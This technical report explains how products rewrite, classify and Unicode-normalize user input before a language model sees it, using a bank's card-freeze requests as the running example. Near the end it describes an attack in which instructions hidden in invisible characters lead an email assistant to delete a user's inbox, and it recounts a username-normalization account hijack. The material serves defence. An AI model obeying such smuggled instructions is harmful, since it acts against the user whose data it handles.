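# Rewriting and normalizing user input before a language model sees it

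## Why wording changes a model's behaviour and what an input layer does

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes text in and produces text in reply. Many products built around a language model process the user's message with another component before the model receives it. This component, the input layer, may correct the spelling, translate the message, rewrite it as a fuller question or sort it into a category. The model that then produces the answer or action the user receives is the main model.

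One reason companies add input layers is to make requests more uniform. People ask for the same thing in very different words, and a language model sometimes responds differently depending on the wording.

Suppose a bank's customers manage their accounts by chatting with an assistant. One customer types "Freeze my debit card." Another types "pls put a hold on my card cant find it". A third writes "I think I left my card in a taxi. Can you make sure nobody can pay with it until I get it back?" In all three cases, the bank wants the assistant to freeze the card, which takes a single function call and stops payments until the customer lifts the freeze. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants can carry out users' requests by calling software tools, and a bank is one of its ten simulated settings.

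The three messages form an intended class, a set of requests that the designers want treated the same way. Membership doesn't depend on shared vocabulary. The taxi message belongs without using the word "freeze", while "How do I freeze my card?" uses the word but only asks for instructions. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as units of language that carry the same meaning, possibly in different words and structures, and shows that deleting a single word, "not", from one of two matching sentences makes them mean opposite things. An intended class can be looser than a set of paraphrases, because the taxi is extra information that the bank has decided makes no difference to what should happen.

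### Testing a few requests and trusting the rest

Nobody at the bank can try every possible message before launch. Testers of ordinary software have the same problem, and their standard solution is equivalence partitioning. The technique is part of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board's basic curriculum for certifying testers, the current *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (Cerquozzi, Decoutere and colleagues, 2024). According to ASTQB's *Test Analysis and Design*, the tester divides the possible inputs into partitions and expects the program to process every member of a partition in the same way. If one member exposes a defect, any other member should do so too, so one test per partition is enough.

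*Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the assistant of Ryt Bank in Malaysia, which makes transfers that customers request in conversation. Leaving aside the day's total, which the rule also counts, a transfer to another person needs two-factor authentication above 250 ringgit and a single confirmation below that. This is easy to test. A tester would try a small transfer, a large one and an invalid amount such as zero, then probably add 250 and 250.01, because programmers often make mistakes at boundaries. *Boundary Value Analysis white paper* (Roman, 2025) notes that this last step works only for partitions whose members have an order. Unlike amounts of money, ways of asking to freeze a card have no order, so a tester can't identify the outermost phrasing that still means "freeze my card".

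The whole method rests on an assumption that Gaudel and Le Gall (2008), in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, call the uniformity hypothesis. For a class C, it comes to this:

if the program passes the test for one x in C, then it passes for every y in C.

Testing also relies on the program being deterministic, meaning that its results do not depend on hidden internal state. An erratic system can pass a set of tests and fail later.

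O'Reilly's *Functional Criteria*, a textbook chapter, justifies a tester's assumption of uniformity by defining each class as the inputs that the program processes in the same way. Anyone with the source code can check this for the transfer rule, because the code compares the amount with 250 and every smaller valid amount goes down the same branch. A language model has no branch for "requests to freeze a card". It breaks a message into small pieces of text, called tokens, and all of them feed into the calculation that produces the reply, so changing a word changes the calculation. The reply usually comes out equivalent anyway, because training has pushed the model that way, but nothing in the model's construction guarantees it. The bank defined its class by what customers mean, which doesn't establish the uniformity hypothesis, because that is a claim about what the program does.

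Testers can still apply the technique to assistants if they divide up parameter values instead of sentences. In its evaluation of existing test collections, *TAI3* (2025) has GPT-4o convert each written instruction into parameters for the software function involved, and then divide each parameter's values into valid, invalid and underspecified classes. This doesn't reduce the variety of sentences that could lead to any one value.

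### How far wording moves the answer

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews older measurements in which accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent ways of formatting the same prompt, and by 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. These are extremes from old models, and they are a poor guide to a typical request today.

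*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, September 2025) gives a better idea of how much rewording usually matters. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six standard tests, and 34 models answered the originals and the paraphrases. Each model's most probable option counted as its answer, which ruled out random variation from sampling. On average, models gave at least two different answers to 15–30% of questions, even though the paraphrases were meant to preserve the meaning. The models' ranking hardly changed, but on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, 28 of the 34 scored worse with the paraphrases than with the original wording.

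However, a model can respond the same way to every wording of a request and still be wrong, as a bank assistant would if it never froze any card. The five models at the bottom of the list all scored about 24%, roughly what guessing yields with four options, and their scores on each test were almost identical, as you would expect if they picked the same option regardless of the question. More consistent models tended to be less accurate among the smaller models, but more accurate among the larger ones.

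Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, let 13 models answer freely and screened the paraphrases more strictly. They discarded any that overlapped too heavily with the original, and kept the rest only if two separate automatic checks found the meaning intact. Average accuracy mostly moved by 0–5 points, but for some models up to 47% of the question sets contained conflicting results. The average moved so little because a model loses some questions when the wording changes and gains others. One small model, Qwen 3 1.7B, had exactly the same accuracy before and after paraphrasing on a test of common misconceptions, although its result changed on 23% of the individual questions. These errors still matter to the bank, because a customer whose card stays active isn't helped when the model gets another customer's request right.

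Scores are much lower when a model gets credit for a problem only if it solves every rewording, as in *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026). On grade-school mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 94.8% with the original wording and 38.0% by this stricter count. However, the paper's tests used about twenty rewordings per problem, and one wrong answer was enough to fail a problem. Some rewordings also went well beyond paraphrase (one recast a sum about books on a shelf as an artist's display). The 38.0% shows that solving a problem in one wording doesn't guarantee solving it in others, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails on any single rewording.

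Has the effect shrunk in newer models? Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, whose latest version dates from October 2026, tested two commercial models of late 2025 beside several open ones. For each kind of change they took the worst loss of accuracy, in percentage points, and averaged it over six multiple-choice tests:

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level noise | Paraphrase |
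|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.32 | 5.66 |
| Qwen-32b | 7.54 | 0.49 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 9.42 | 0.00 |

In the right-hand column, clean paraphrases change average scores little, except for GPT-5 in its minimal mode. The 0.38 for Claude Opus 4.5 is weak evidence of progress, because the much smaller and older Llama lost nothing. As noted above, averages can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrases may standardize the language and so make the questions easier. Some input layers do roughly this on purpose. Messy typing lowered every model's score by several points. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude only slightly, reducing its average loss under three kinds of word-level noise from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

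The evidence is thinner for models released in 2026. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) study whether models attend to a person or animal in little danger before an object in real danger. As a side check, they reworded 262 of their prompts for four models. None of the models showed a statistically reliable shift in its overall rate of choices. But the margins of error were wide (for GLM 5.3 Flash, from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of 9), and a steady overall rate can again hide changes on single prompts.

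The same study is relevant to the determinism condition. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received the identical text four times at its lowest thinking setting, it made both choices at least once on 35% of the prompts. Those prompts were dilemmas, where a model might well vary its choice, unlike a request to freeze a card. Still, some variation in behaviour does not come from wording, so making the wording uniform cannot remove it.

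Larger models do seem less sensitive to wording. Faghih and colleagues found this within a single model family, where longer reasoning also helped. The effect has not disappeared, and it is hard to say how large it is for individual requests in the newest models. Most of the figures also come from exam questions and sums, and a modern assistant probably mishandles far fewer than a fifth of requests to freeze a card. But if the rate is one in a thousand and the bank receives 50,000 such requests a year, fifty people a year will have a lost card that still works.

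One remedy is to train the main model to ignore wording. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared the available methods under controlled conditions. Training helped, but the gap between the best and worst prompt remained as high as 40–57% of performance, and two purpose-built methods often failed to beat a simple rule for grouping the training examples. A bank that rents its main model from another company may not be able to retrain it, but it can change the input the model receives.

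### One request on its way to the main model

Suppose the bank does this, and follow the second customer's message, "pls put a hold on my card cant find it".

The app sends the text and the customer's identity to the bank's server. Text copied from elsewhere can contain invisible characters or letters that look ordinary but have a different computer code. A small program then replaces or removes these, a step called character normalization. A person looking at the screen would usually notice no change.

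Next, a second language model may turn the message into "Please freeze my debit card. I cannot find it." An input layer that uses a language model to produce new text is a rewriter, and its work is free-text rewriting. Instead of this step, or after it, a classifier may assign the message to an entry on a fixed list, such as FREEZE_CARD, perhaps with a field for which card. The classifier outputs a label or a structured record rather than a sentence.

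The main model receives the result, calls the function that freezes the card and writes a confirmation. Few products need all of these steps. If the layer turns all three customers' messages into the same canonical form, a single representation for every request in the class, the main model has one input to handle instead of three. But the layer, rather than the main model, now has to recognize that the message about the taxi is a request to freeze a card.

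Chua and colleagues describe a working example, Ryt Bank's assistant. Each message passes through a content check, an intent classifier and a component that prepares the action, and the customer must approve a summary before any money moves. The classifier labels both "tsfr 200 to bank acc" and "pay people I owe" as PAYMENT. The payment component then extracts five fields, including the recipient, the bank and the amount, and asks a follow-up question if something is missing. The label determines only which component handles the message next. The payment component still works from the customer's own words, so it could in principle extract different amounts from two phrasings that share a label.

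The Ryt system also shows that uniformity is often a by-product of steps that serve other purposes. Its content check enforces policy by blocking attempts to manipulate the assistant and requests for harmful material. For general questions, a model uses the earlier conversation to rewrite "How many can I save?" as "How many favorite transferees can I save?", because a search of the bank's help pages would find little with the short version. Other layers rewrite input to reduce cost. *Closing the Social-Semantic Gap* (2026) presents one that shortens prompts before they reach a paid model in the cloud. It saved 165 tokens, or 67%, on one bank customer's 182-word complaint about a lost login.

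Some layers are designed specifically to make a model's results more stable. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analyses 132,000 prompt variations, finds that specialist terms and explicit instructions are associated with stable results, and builds a rewriting agent that adds both. Developers' reasons for building a layer determine what they measure. A team that built its layer to save money will check its costs and perhaps the quality of the answers, but it has no particular reason to check whether the layer turns two customers' reports of a lost card into the same text.

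## What makes a form canonical

Think of an input layer as a function c, which takes a request x and returns a form c(x). The form may be a sentence, a label such as FREEZE_CARD or a structured record. It is canonical if c meets three conditions:

1. If x₁ and x₂ belong to the same intended class, then c(x₁) = c(x₂).
2. If x₁ and x₂ belong to different intended classes, then c(x₁) ≠ c(x₂).
3. If forms are themselves valid inputs, then c(c(x)) = c(x).

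The first condition is the reason for having the layer. The second rules out meeting the first by simply giving every request the same form. The third means that putting a form back through the layer changes nothing.

Programmers dealt with this problem long before language models, because software often has to decide whether two web addresses or email addresses are the same. According to *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes* (Thaler, 2013), perhaps the most common method is to convert each address to a canonical form and check whether the results match exactly. This works well when there is a single accepted rule for comparison. For the "http" at the start of a web address, for example, the rule is to ignore capitalization. Thaler puts people's names in a separate category, because no single rule determines when two names match. Requests to a bank are similar. No accepted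 rule determines whether the message about the taxi means the same as "Freeze my debit card", so the bank has to decide which messages belong in each class, and the layer can only approximate that decision.

The right classes also depend on what the form is for. *Comparison, Equivalence and Canonicalization of Internationalized Resource Identifiers* (Masinter and Duerst, 2012), an expired draft internet standard, describes software that treats a site's address as the same with or without a final slash. Other software uses web addresses purely as names and compares them character by character, so it treats the two versions as different addresses. Similarly, the taxi makes no difference to the bank's freeze function, but a team studying how customers lose their cards might want a separate class for it.

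The third condition follows from the first if the form is a message with the same meaning as the original. In that case x and c(x) belong to the same class, so they must have the same form. If a second pass changes the text, either the first pass moved the request out of its class or the layer has two forms for one class. A team can run this check without labelling any requests, but passing it proves little, because a layer would pass even if it returned every message unchanged or turned every message into "Please freeze my debit card."

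Language models can fail this check even when they preserve the meaning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a sentence, then repeatedly paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The text tended to alternate between two wordings instead of settling on one, so each version resembled the one two steps earlier. In one example, GPT-4o mini went from "a safeguard to prevent" to "a protection to stop" and back again. This is a harsh test of a rewriter, because asking for a paraphrase invites new wording, while a rewriter would be told to produce a standard version. But the same alternation appeared when the models had to polish or clarify a paragraph, which is closer to a rewriter's job. Some ordinary text-cleaning software also fails the check.

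### Over-merging and splitting

A layer over-merges when it gives the same form to requests that need different treatment, which breaks the second condition. It splits when it gives different forms to requests that should be treated alike, which breaks the first. Designers can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Thaler works out the consequences for access control:

| Error | If a match grants access | If a match blocks access |
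|---|---|---|
| Over-merging | An outsider gets in | A legitimate user can't get in |
| Splitting | A legitimate user can't get in | An outsider gets in |

Most security designers consider letting an outsider in far worse than keeping a legitimate user out. Because a match usually grants something, the rules for comparing web addresses strictly avoid matching addresses that identify different resources, and accept that they will sometimes fail to match two that identify the same one.

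Cache designers make the same choice. A cache stores answers to earlier requests and reuses them when a matching request arrives. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) point out in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* that "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription" look similar but need different answers. A cache that treats them as the same request gives a customer the wrong instructions. If it instead separates two requests that could share an answer, the model just has to generate the answer again, which takes a little time and money.

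*Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a PayPal system that answers business questions from company data. The system's cache reuses an answer only if several checks all pass, including checks of the question's region and period and whether it asks about growth or decline. On 200 test questions, the cache never reused an answer wrongly, and it missed 7 of the 54 chances to reuse one correctly. The team filled the test with near misses of the kinds that the checks target, so we can't infer from the result how often errors would occur in ordinary use.

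Another reason to worry more about over-merging is that later components often can't undo it. If requests to pause and to cancel reach the main model only as the same form, it can't treat them differently. But if two requests to freeze a card reach it as different forms, it may still freeze the card both times.

But I wouldn't apply this ranking to every class. → 

Freezing a card is an exception, because the bank can easily reverse a freeze but not a theft. If the layer mistakes "How do I freeze my card?" for a request to freeze it, the customer has to lift the freeze. If it splits off the message about the taxi and treats it as a general question, the customer may get a help page while somebody else spends their money. Splitting does less harm in a cache, where the fallback (what the product does when the layer doesn't supply a usable form) is the full model. Masinter and Duerst mention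 another exception, deleting outdated copies from a cache. Deleting one copy too many does little harm, but overlooking one because its address looks different leaves old information in use.

Two components can also use different rules to decide whether two inputs are the same. In Thaler's hypothetical example, an employee called Chuck registers the account name "alice#stuff". The employer's software treats this as a new name and issues Chuck a pass for it. The service that accepts the pass ignores everything after the "#" and opens Alice's account. A bank would have a similar problem if its content check and its main model used different forms of the same message.

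### Consistency and accuracy

A layer can treat a class uniformly and still give it the wrong form. Basu (2026), in *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, separates two probabilities:

Accuracy = P(c(x) = the correct form of x)

Consistency = P(c(x₁) = c(x₂), given that x₁ and x₂ have the same intent)

Suppose a classifier labels every request to freeze a card REPLACE_CARD and every request to replace one FREEZE_CARD. Its accuracy is zero, but its consistency is 100%. If the labels serve only as cache keys, the swap does no harm, because a key can have any name as long as no other kind of request shares it. The product uses the customer's own words to determine how to handle the first freeze request, stores the result under REPLACE_CARD, and finds it there when the next freeze request arrives.

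If the label selects a function or a policy, however, every customer who wants a temporary freeze gets a replacement card, and the old one may be permanently cancelled.

*Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization* (Bindschaedler, 2026) makes a similar distinction between reusing results correctly and interpreting the user's question correctly. The system turns questions about business data into structured records and reuses a stored result when two records match. In 1,395 controlled queries, it never returned a result that differed from running the query afresh. Bindschaedler then tried 63 deliberately difficult questions, most of them ambiguous. GPT-4o mini produced the right record for 28 of them and an invalid record for 5. The other 30 records passed every format check but misstated what the user meant. Two such records can match, and the cache would not reject them.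 Claude 3.5 Haiku got 38 of the 63 right, though both models are now old.

### Homogeneity and completeness

Consistency can't be the only measure, because a layer that gives every request the same form scores 100%. Basu therefore borrows two scores from research on clustering, the sorting of items into groups. Both use entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(Intent) is the uncertainty about a randomly chosen request's intent, and H(Intent|Key) is the uncertainty that remains once you know its key, meaning the form that the layer gave it. The scores are:

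Homogeneity: h = 1 − H(Intent|Key) / H(Intent)

Completeness: q = 1 − H(Key|Intent) / H(Key)

Homogeneity is 1 when each key contains only one intent, so over-merging lowers it. Completeness is 1 when each intent has only one key, so splitting an intent across keys lowers it. (Basu writes completeness as c, but this report already uses that letter for the layer.)

Take eight requests, four to freeze a card and four to replace one. The layer gets seven right but gives the message about the taxi the wrong key:

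| Key | Requests to freeze | Requests to replace |
|---|---|---|
| FREEZE_CARD | 3 | 0 |
| REPLACE_CARD | 1 | 4 |

Accuracy is 7/8, or 87.5%. For homogeneity, start with H(Intent), which is 1 bit because the two intents are equally common. The FREEZE_CARD key leaves no uncertainty, since all three of its requests have the same intent. The REPLACE_CARD key has one request of one kind and four of the other, which leaves about 0.722 bits. Five of the eight requests have that key, so:

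H(Intent|Key) = 5/8 × 0.722 ≈ 0.451

h ≈ 1 − 0.451/1 ≈ 0.55

For completeness, the requests to replace a card all have one key and contribute nothing. The requests to freeze one divide three to one, which gives about 0.811 bits, and they make up half the total. The keys themselves divide three to five, so H(Key) is about 0.954 bits. Therefore:

H(Key|Intent) = 1/2 × 0.811 ≈ 0.406

q ≈ 1 − 0.406/0.954 ≈ 0.57

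One wrong key among the eight requests brings both scores below 0.6, so a homogeneity of 0.55 does not mean a 45% error rate. With 100 requests of each kind and one wrong key, accuracy is 99.5% and both scores are about 0.96. For the eight requests, consistency is 75%, because 9 of the 12 pairs with the same intent share a key.

Swapping the names of the two keys would cut accuracy to 12.5% and leave the other three figures unchanged. Measures that don't depend on key names suit a cache, but a team whose keys select functions also needs to measure accuracy. The scores also don't reflect how much harm an error does, so confusing a freeze with a permanent cancellation counts the same as confusing it with a request for opening hours, if the number of requests is the same.

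Neither score is much use alone. If each of the eight requests had its own key, homogeneity would be a perfect 1, while completeness would be only 1/3. Basu proposes making completeness as high as possible while keeping homogeneity above a chosen minimum, which reflects the greater danger of over-merging. But a minimum of 0.95 doesn't guarantee that at most 5% of reused answers are wrong, because homogeneity isn't a percentage of requests.

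### What a form should keep

A layer can't give many messages the same form without losing information. The standard request to freeze a card is meant to leave out the taxi, the spelling mistakes and the "pls". Bindschaedler's design sensibly keeps everything that can affect the result and drops the rest. For "Show total revenue by region for electronics in Q1 2024", the record contains the type of calculation (a sum), the column to add up, the grouping by region, the product category and the exact start and end dates. If a user asks for figures by region and month, the record doesn't preserve the order of those two groupings, because it doesn't affect the numbers.

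By this rule, "check email" and "send email" need different forms because they require an assistant to call different tools. An embedding model converts text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. Basu gives a similarity of 0.91 for the two email requests, but only about 0.65 for "Check NVDA price" and "What's NVDA trading at?", which mean the same thing. Any similarity threshold low enough to group the two price requests would also group the two email requests.

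Basu's own forms consist of an action and a target. "Check email from Alice" becomes the pair (retrieve_email, email). The key leaves out Alice's name so that requests about Alice and Bob can share a plan, and the layer passes the name on separately so that the plan fetches the right messages.

"Total sales last quarter" and "average sales last quarter" are also misleadingly similar. Bindschaedler says their results differ by a factor of 2 to 10. A record with a field for the type of calculation keeps them apart, but one with only the subject and the period would merge them, however well the model understood the question.

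A negation can reverse a request while leaving most of its words in place. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested four embedding models on sets of requests such as "I want to order a pizza", "I need pizza" and "I don't want to order pizza". In 76–81% of cases, the models placed the refusal, not the paraphrase, closer to the first request. When a hint such as "I am really hungry" replaced the paraphrase, they placed the hint closer than the refusal less than 4% of the time. The message about the taxi also leaves the reader to infer part of what the customer wants.

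Those models are old, but the problem persists. Rathore and colleagues report that the embedding model in PayPal's system often gives pairs like "revenue growth" and "revenue decline" a similarity above 0.95. Zhang and colleagues observe that customers often use negation after a system has misunderstood them. A message like "No, I don't want to freeze it" is therefore likely to come just after the layer has made a mistake, when a second one would be especially annoying.

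"How much did I spend last month?" is harder, because the text alone doesn't determine the right form. "Last month" means November in a message sent on 5 December and December in one sent on 5 January, so c needs the date as well as the words. If the form keeps "last month", a cache could answer the January question with November's figures. Bindschaedler's difficult questions included 12 that used a relative date without giving the current date. GPT-4o mini got 2 right and produced valid but wrong forms for the other 10.

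Supplying the date solves most of this, but some customers may mean the past 30 days instead of the calendar month. The three conditions assume that every request belongs to exactly one class. If this one could belong to either of two, no choice of c(x) is certain to be right. Masinter and Duerst allow a comparison to have a third outcome besides "equivalent" and "different", which is that equivalence cannot be determined. An input layer can similarly abstain, assigning no form when its confidence is too low. The bank can then ask the customer which dates they mean.

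### When the class itself is too broad

Suppose a customer writes, "Freeze my card. My ex is here and is threatening to hurt me if I don't hand over the PIN." The layer returns FREEZE_CARD, as the bank designed it to. The main model receives only that label, so it freezes the card and sends its usual confirmation, and nothing in the product responds to the danger the customer is in.

The layer has met all three conditions. If the bank tested it against its own list of classes, this request would count as a success, and a layer that handled every request this way could score 100% for accuracy and 1 for both homogeneity and completeness. The mistake is the bank's decision that the circumstances of a freeze never matter. These scores can't reveal it because they measure only how well the layer's output matches the bank's classes, not whether those classes are right.

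Broader classes can improve the scores because there are fewer distinctions to get wrong. In one of Basu's comparisons, grouping requests by target alone gave 92.7% accuracy, against 90.1% for grouping by action and target, even though the broader grouping merges checking email with sending it. Basu also reduces 528 detailed intents to 20 classes, one of which contains "find a recipe", "get directions" and "recommend a movie". That label may be enough for deciding to search the web, but it couldn't replace the message because it omits what to search for.

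Xin and Abouelseoud provide some evidence of how often the answer to one question doesn't suit another question in the same class. One person examined pairs of questions from public test collections, without seeing their labels, and judged whether the stored answer to one question would serve for the other. In the two collections with real answers, the stored answer failed outright for 4 of 50 moderately similar pairs from the same class. Across all three collections, it was only partly suitable for 23 of 75 such pairs. Some of these failures may be due to a poor stored answer rather than a broad class.

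The labels also wrongly separated some questions that could share an answer. The same person judged 75 nearly identical pairs that the collections put in different classes but a language model considered the same question. In 66 of them, the answer could be reused unchanged. One pair differed only in the order of the words "credit card" and "login". A team that measures its layer against labels like these would count some harmless matches as over-merging and overlook some harmful ones.

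The bank could create a separate class for requests that mention danger, or keep FREEZE_CARD and add a field for danger. Either would work for threats, but only because somebody anticipated them. The bank could instead pass the customer's original message to the main model along with the form, much as Ryt Bank's payment component still works from the customer's own words. The main model might then respond to the threat, or to something else nobody planned for, but it would also receive all the differences in wording that the layer was meant to remove.

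## Normalizing characters

Two messages can look identical on a screen and still reach the model as different tokens. Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses to store text, gives each character a number called a code point, but some characters can be encoded in more than one way. The é in "José" can be the single code point U+00E9, or a plain e (U+0065) followed by U+0301, an accent that attaches to the letter before it. Gorman and Pinter (2024) point out in *Don't Touch My Diacritics* that the two versions look the same, but they are unequal when software compares them directly. If a bank customer saved a payee under one version of "José" and now types the other, a simple search won't find the payee.

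Language models have the same problem because of their tokenizers, which break text into tokens. Most tokenizers first split the text into chunks. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) shows that some of the splitting rules match only letters, so they separate an e from an accent stored as its own character but keep the single-character é whole. A vocabulary can even contain two é tokens that look the same, as Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues note in *TokSuite* (2025).

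### The four normal forms

Unicode normalization replaces such variants with one standard version. The specification, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent strings represent the same characters and should always look and behave alike, as the two versions of é do. Compatibility equivalence is looser and also covers pairs like ² and 2, which share an underlying character but look different. For each kind, a program can either split accented letters into parts or join the parts together, which gives four forms:

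| Form | Equivalence | é becomes | ² becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | Canonical | e + accent | ² |
| NFC | Canonical | é | ² |
| NFKD | Compatibility | e + accent | 2 |
| NFKC | Compatibility | é | 2 |

The program first splits every character that has an entry in the standard's tables. It then puts the accents on each letter into a standard order, so that a q with a dot above and a dot below comes out the same whichever dot the writer entered first. NFD and NFKD stop there. NFC and NFKC then join letters and accents wherever the standard provides a suitable single character. In the first step, NFKC and NFKD also use extra entries that turn ² into 2 and the single-character Roman numeral Ⅳ into the letters IV.

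Normalization can help a little even with ordinary text, and it takes almost no extra work. Gorman and Pinter trained a program to identify grammatical relations in Hindi sentences, using a collection that encoded some letters in two ways. Normalizing the training and test sentences raised the program's score from 87.09 to 87.38.

### Case, spaces and invisible characters

None of the four forms turns "FREEZE" into "freeze", so clean-up programs often add further steps. One is case folding, which removes the difference between capitals and small letters, though the result can depend on how a program does it. *Let's talk about usernames* gives the example of "Straßburg" and "Strassburg", which may match if a program converts both to capitals but not if it converts both to small letters. Folding also merges "US" with "us".

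Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, which differed only in their tokenizers, and tested how capitalization affected their accuracy on easy multiple-choice questions. On average, the models lost 7% of their accuracy when the text was in lowercase and 14% when it was capitalized. A bank's main model would be much larger and probably lose less, so converting input to a single case may not be worth the information it removes.

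Programs also replace tabs, line breaks and repeated spaces with a single space. This is harmless in "freeze  my card", but it damages code and would run together the rows of a pasted bank statement.

Punctuation needs its own rules because no normal form merges the straight apostrophe in "can't" with the curly one that many phones automatically substitute. Databases also change punctuation. *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026) compared published abstracts with the copies that four research databases supplied. PubMed, a medical database, preserved the typographic dashes and quotation marks in only 12 of 2,113 abstracts and replaced them with plain keyboard versions in the others.

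Some characters don't appear on the screen. The zero-width space, for instance, marks where a line may break in languages such as Thai that don't put spaces between words. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) inserted zero-width characters into documents and then ran a clean-up program, which restored 97% of the documents exactly. The other 3% differed only because the program also applied NFKC, which changed characters in the original text.

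But a bank with customers in India or Sri Lanka shouldn't delete every invisible character. Gorman and Pinter explain that Malayalam and Telugu use one, and Marathi and Sinhala another, to stop neighbouring consonants from merging into the wrong shape. Removing accents is even riskier, because in Greek only the accent's position distinguishes νόμος, "law", from νομός, "county".

Unicode treats look-alike letters from different alphabets, such as the Cyrillic а and the Latin a, as separate letters, and no normal form merges them. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-written text, therefore adds a hand-picked table of replacements. That works for English, but such a table would corrupt a message in Russian.

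### What compatibility forms destroy

NFKC can over-merge characters. If a customer copies "£25²" from the bank's list of fees, where the small 2 refers to a footnote, NFKC turns it into "£252". An interest rate of "3½%" becomes "31⁄2%", which looks like thirty-one halves. In mathematics, x² and x2 mean different things, and *Data interference* (2025) makes the same point about a subscript 5. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

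NFKC can help models read decorative Unicode characters, such as circled or script letters, which people sometimes paste from websites that generate them. When Altıntaş and colleagues rewrote their questions in these characters, the 14 models they tested lost 53% of their accuracy on average. The model with the tokenizer from XGLM, an older multilingual model, lost only 11%, which the researchers attribute to the tokenizer's NFKC step. The tokenizers differ in other ways too, but the same model did worst of all on a set of changes that NFKC doesn't reverse, including upside-down and hyphenated text, which supports their explanation. Training larger models for longer doesn't seem to remove the weakness. Twenty ready-made models, including one with 30 billion parameters, still lost 46% on average, though none of them is a leading model of 2026.

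A product can use different forms for different purposes. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans up the text of scanned books, applies NFC to the text it publishes and keeps the accents, dashes and curly quotes. It uses NFKC and flattened whitespace only internally, to check whether two passages are the same. The bank could likewise search its cache with an NFKC copy of a message and send the main model the NFC version, which preserves "£25²".

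### Why normalization can be exact

Character normalization is the one kind of input layer whose behaviour anyone can specify exactly and prove. For the other kinds, designers have to judge which requests mean the same thing. Here the Unicode Consortium's tables already settle whether any two strings are equivalent. If the intended classes are the sets of canonically equivalent strings, NFC meets all three conditions for a canonical form:

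1. Equivalent strings have the same NFC form. The Consortium calls this uniqueness and makes it the most important goal of the design.
2. Strings that are not equivalent have different NFC forms. Every string is equivalent to its own NFC form, so two strings with the same NFC form must be equivalent to each other.
3. A second pass changes nothing. A string x and its form NFC(x) are equivalent, so by uniqueness NFC(NFC(x)) = NFC(x).

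The same argument works for NFKC if the classes are sets of compatibility-equivalent strings. A program that implements the rules may contain mistakes, so the Consortium publishes a file of test cases that every correct implementation must pass. It also guarantees that any two versions of Unicode will normalize a string to the same result if both include all its characters.

This certainty is possible only because the classes are so small. All four forms leave ASCII text (the unaccented letters, digits and basic punctuation of an American keyboard) unchanged. "Freeze my debit card" and "pls put a hold on my card cant find it" are both ASCII, so normalization changes neither. Case folding and whitespace cleanup don't make them match either. A layer that merges them has to work on meaning, because nobody can write a complete table of the ways to ask for a frozen card.

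### When a second pass changes the text

The proof covers a single normal form, but most clean-up programs chain several steps. A chain can fail the test c(c(x)) = c(x) even if every step passes it. For example, a program might apply NFC and then delete zero-width spaces. If a zero-width space sits between an e and its accent, NFC can't join them. Deleting the space puts them side by side, but they only become é if the program runs again. Deleting first and applying NFC last fixes this. Joining two normalized strings can cause the same problem, so a bank that inserts a customer's message into a longer prompt should normalize the finished prompt.

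Spotify described a much more serious failure of its own in a 2013 engineering post, *Creative usernames and Spotify account hijacking*. The company converted usernames to a canonical form so that "BigBird" and "bigbird" couldn't be two accounts. To take over the account "bigbird" (Spotify's made-up example), an attacker registered the same name in small raised capitals. Converting this name once produced "BIGBIRD", which nobody had taken, so Spotify created the account. The attacker then requested a password reset and used the emailed link. At that point the software converted the name a second time, from "BIGBIRD" to "bigbird", and changed the password of the victim's account.

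The conversion rules covered only Unicode 3.2, which didn't include the raised capitals. Spotify's software originally rejected such characters, but an upgrade from Python 2.4 to 2.5 disabled that check without anyone noticing. Spotify fixed the problem by converting each new name twice and refusing it if the second pass changed the result.

*Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, warns that attackers can write instructions in invisible characters that a model can read and a person can't see. In its example, a user asks an assistant to summarize an email, and the assistant follows a hidden instruction to delete the whole inbox. A filter can remove these characters, but in Java a single pass may not be enough, because removing one can join leftover fragments into a new invisible character. AWS recommends removing stray fragments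 as well and repeating the clean-up until nothing changes.

This loop always ends, because each pass that changes the text also shortens it. Repeating a step until the text stops changing wouldn't work for every layer, since the models that alternated between two paraphrases of a sentence could go on forever. AWS's clean-up also has a small drawback. The flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales depend on the same invisible characters, so a model may receive plain black flags instead.

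### Normalize before checking

A content check, such as the one that blocks harmful requests in Ryt Bank's assistant, must run on the same normalized text that the main model will receive. The bank should therefore normalize the message first, then check it, and make no changes after that. Programmers get this order wrong often enough that MITRE's standard catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for it, *CWE-180*.

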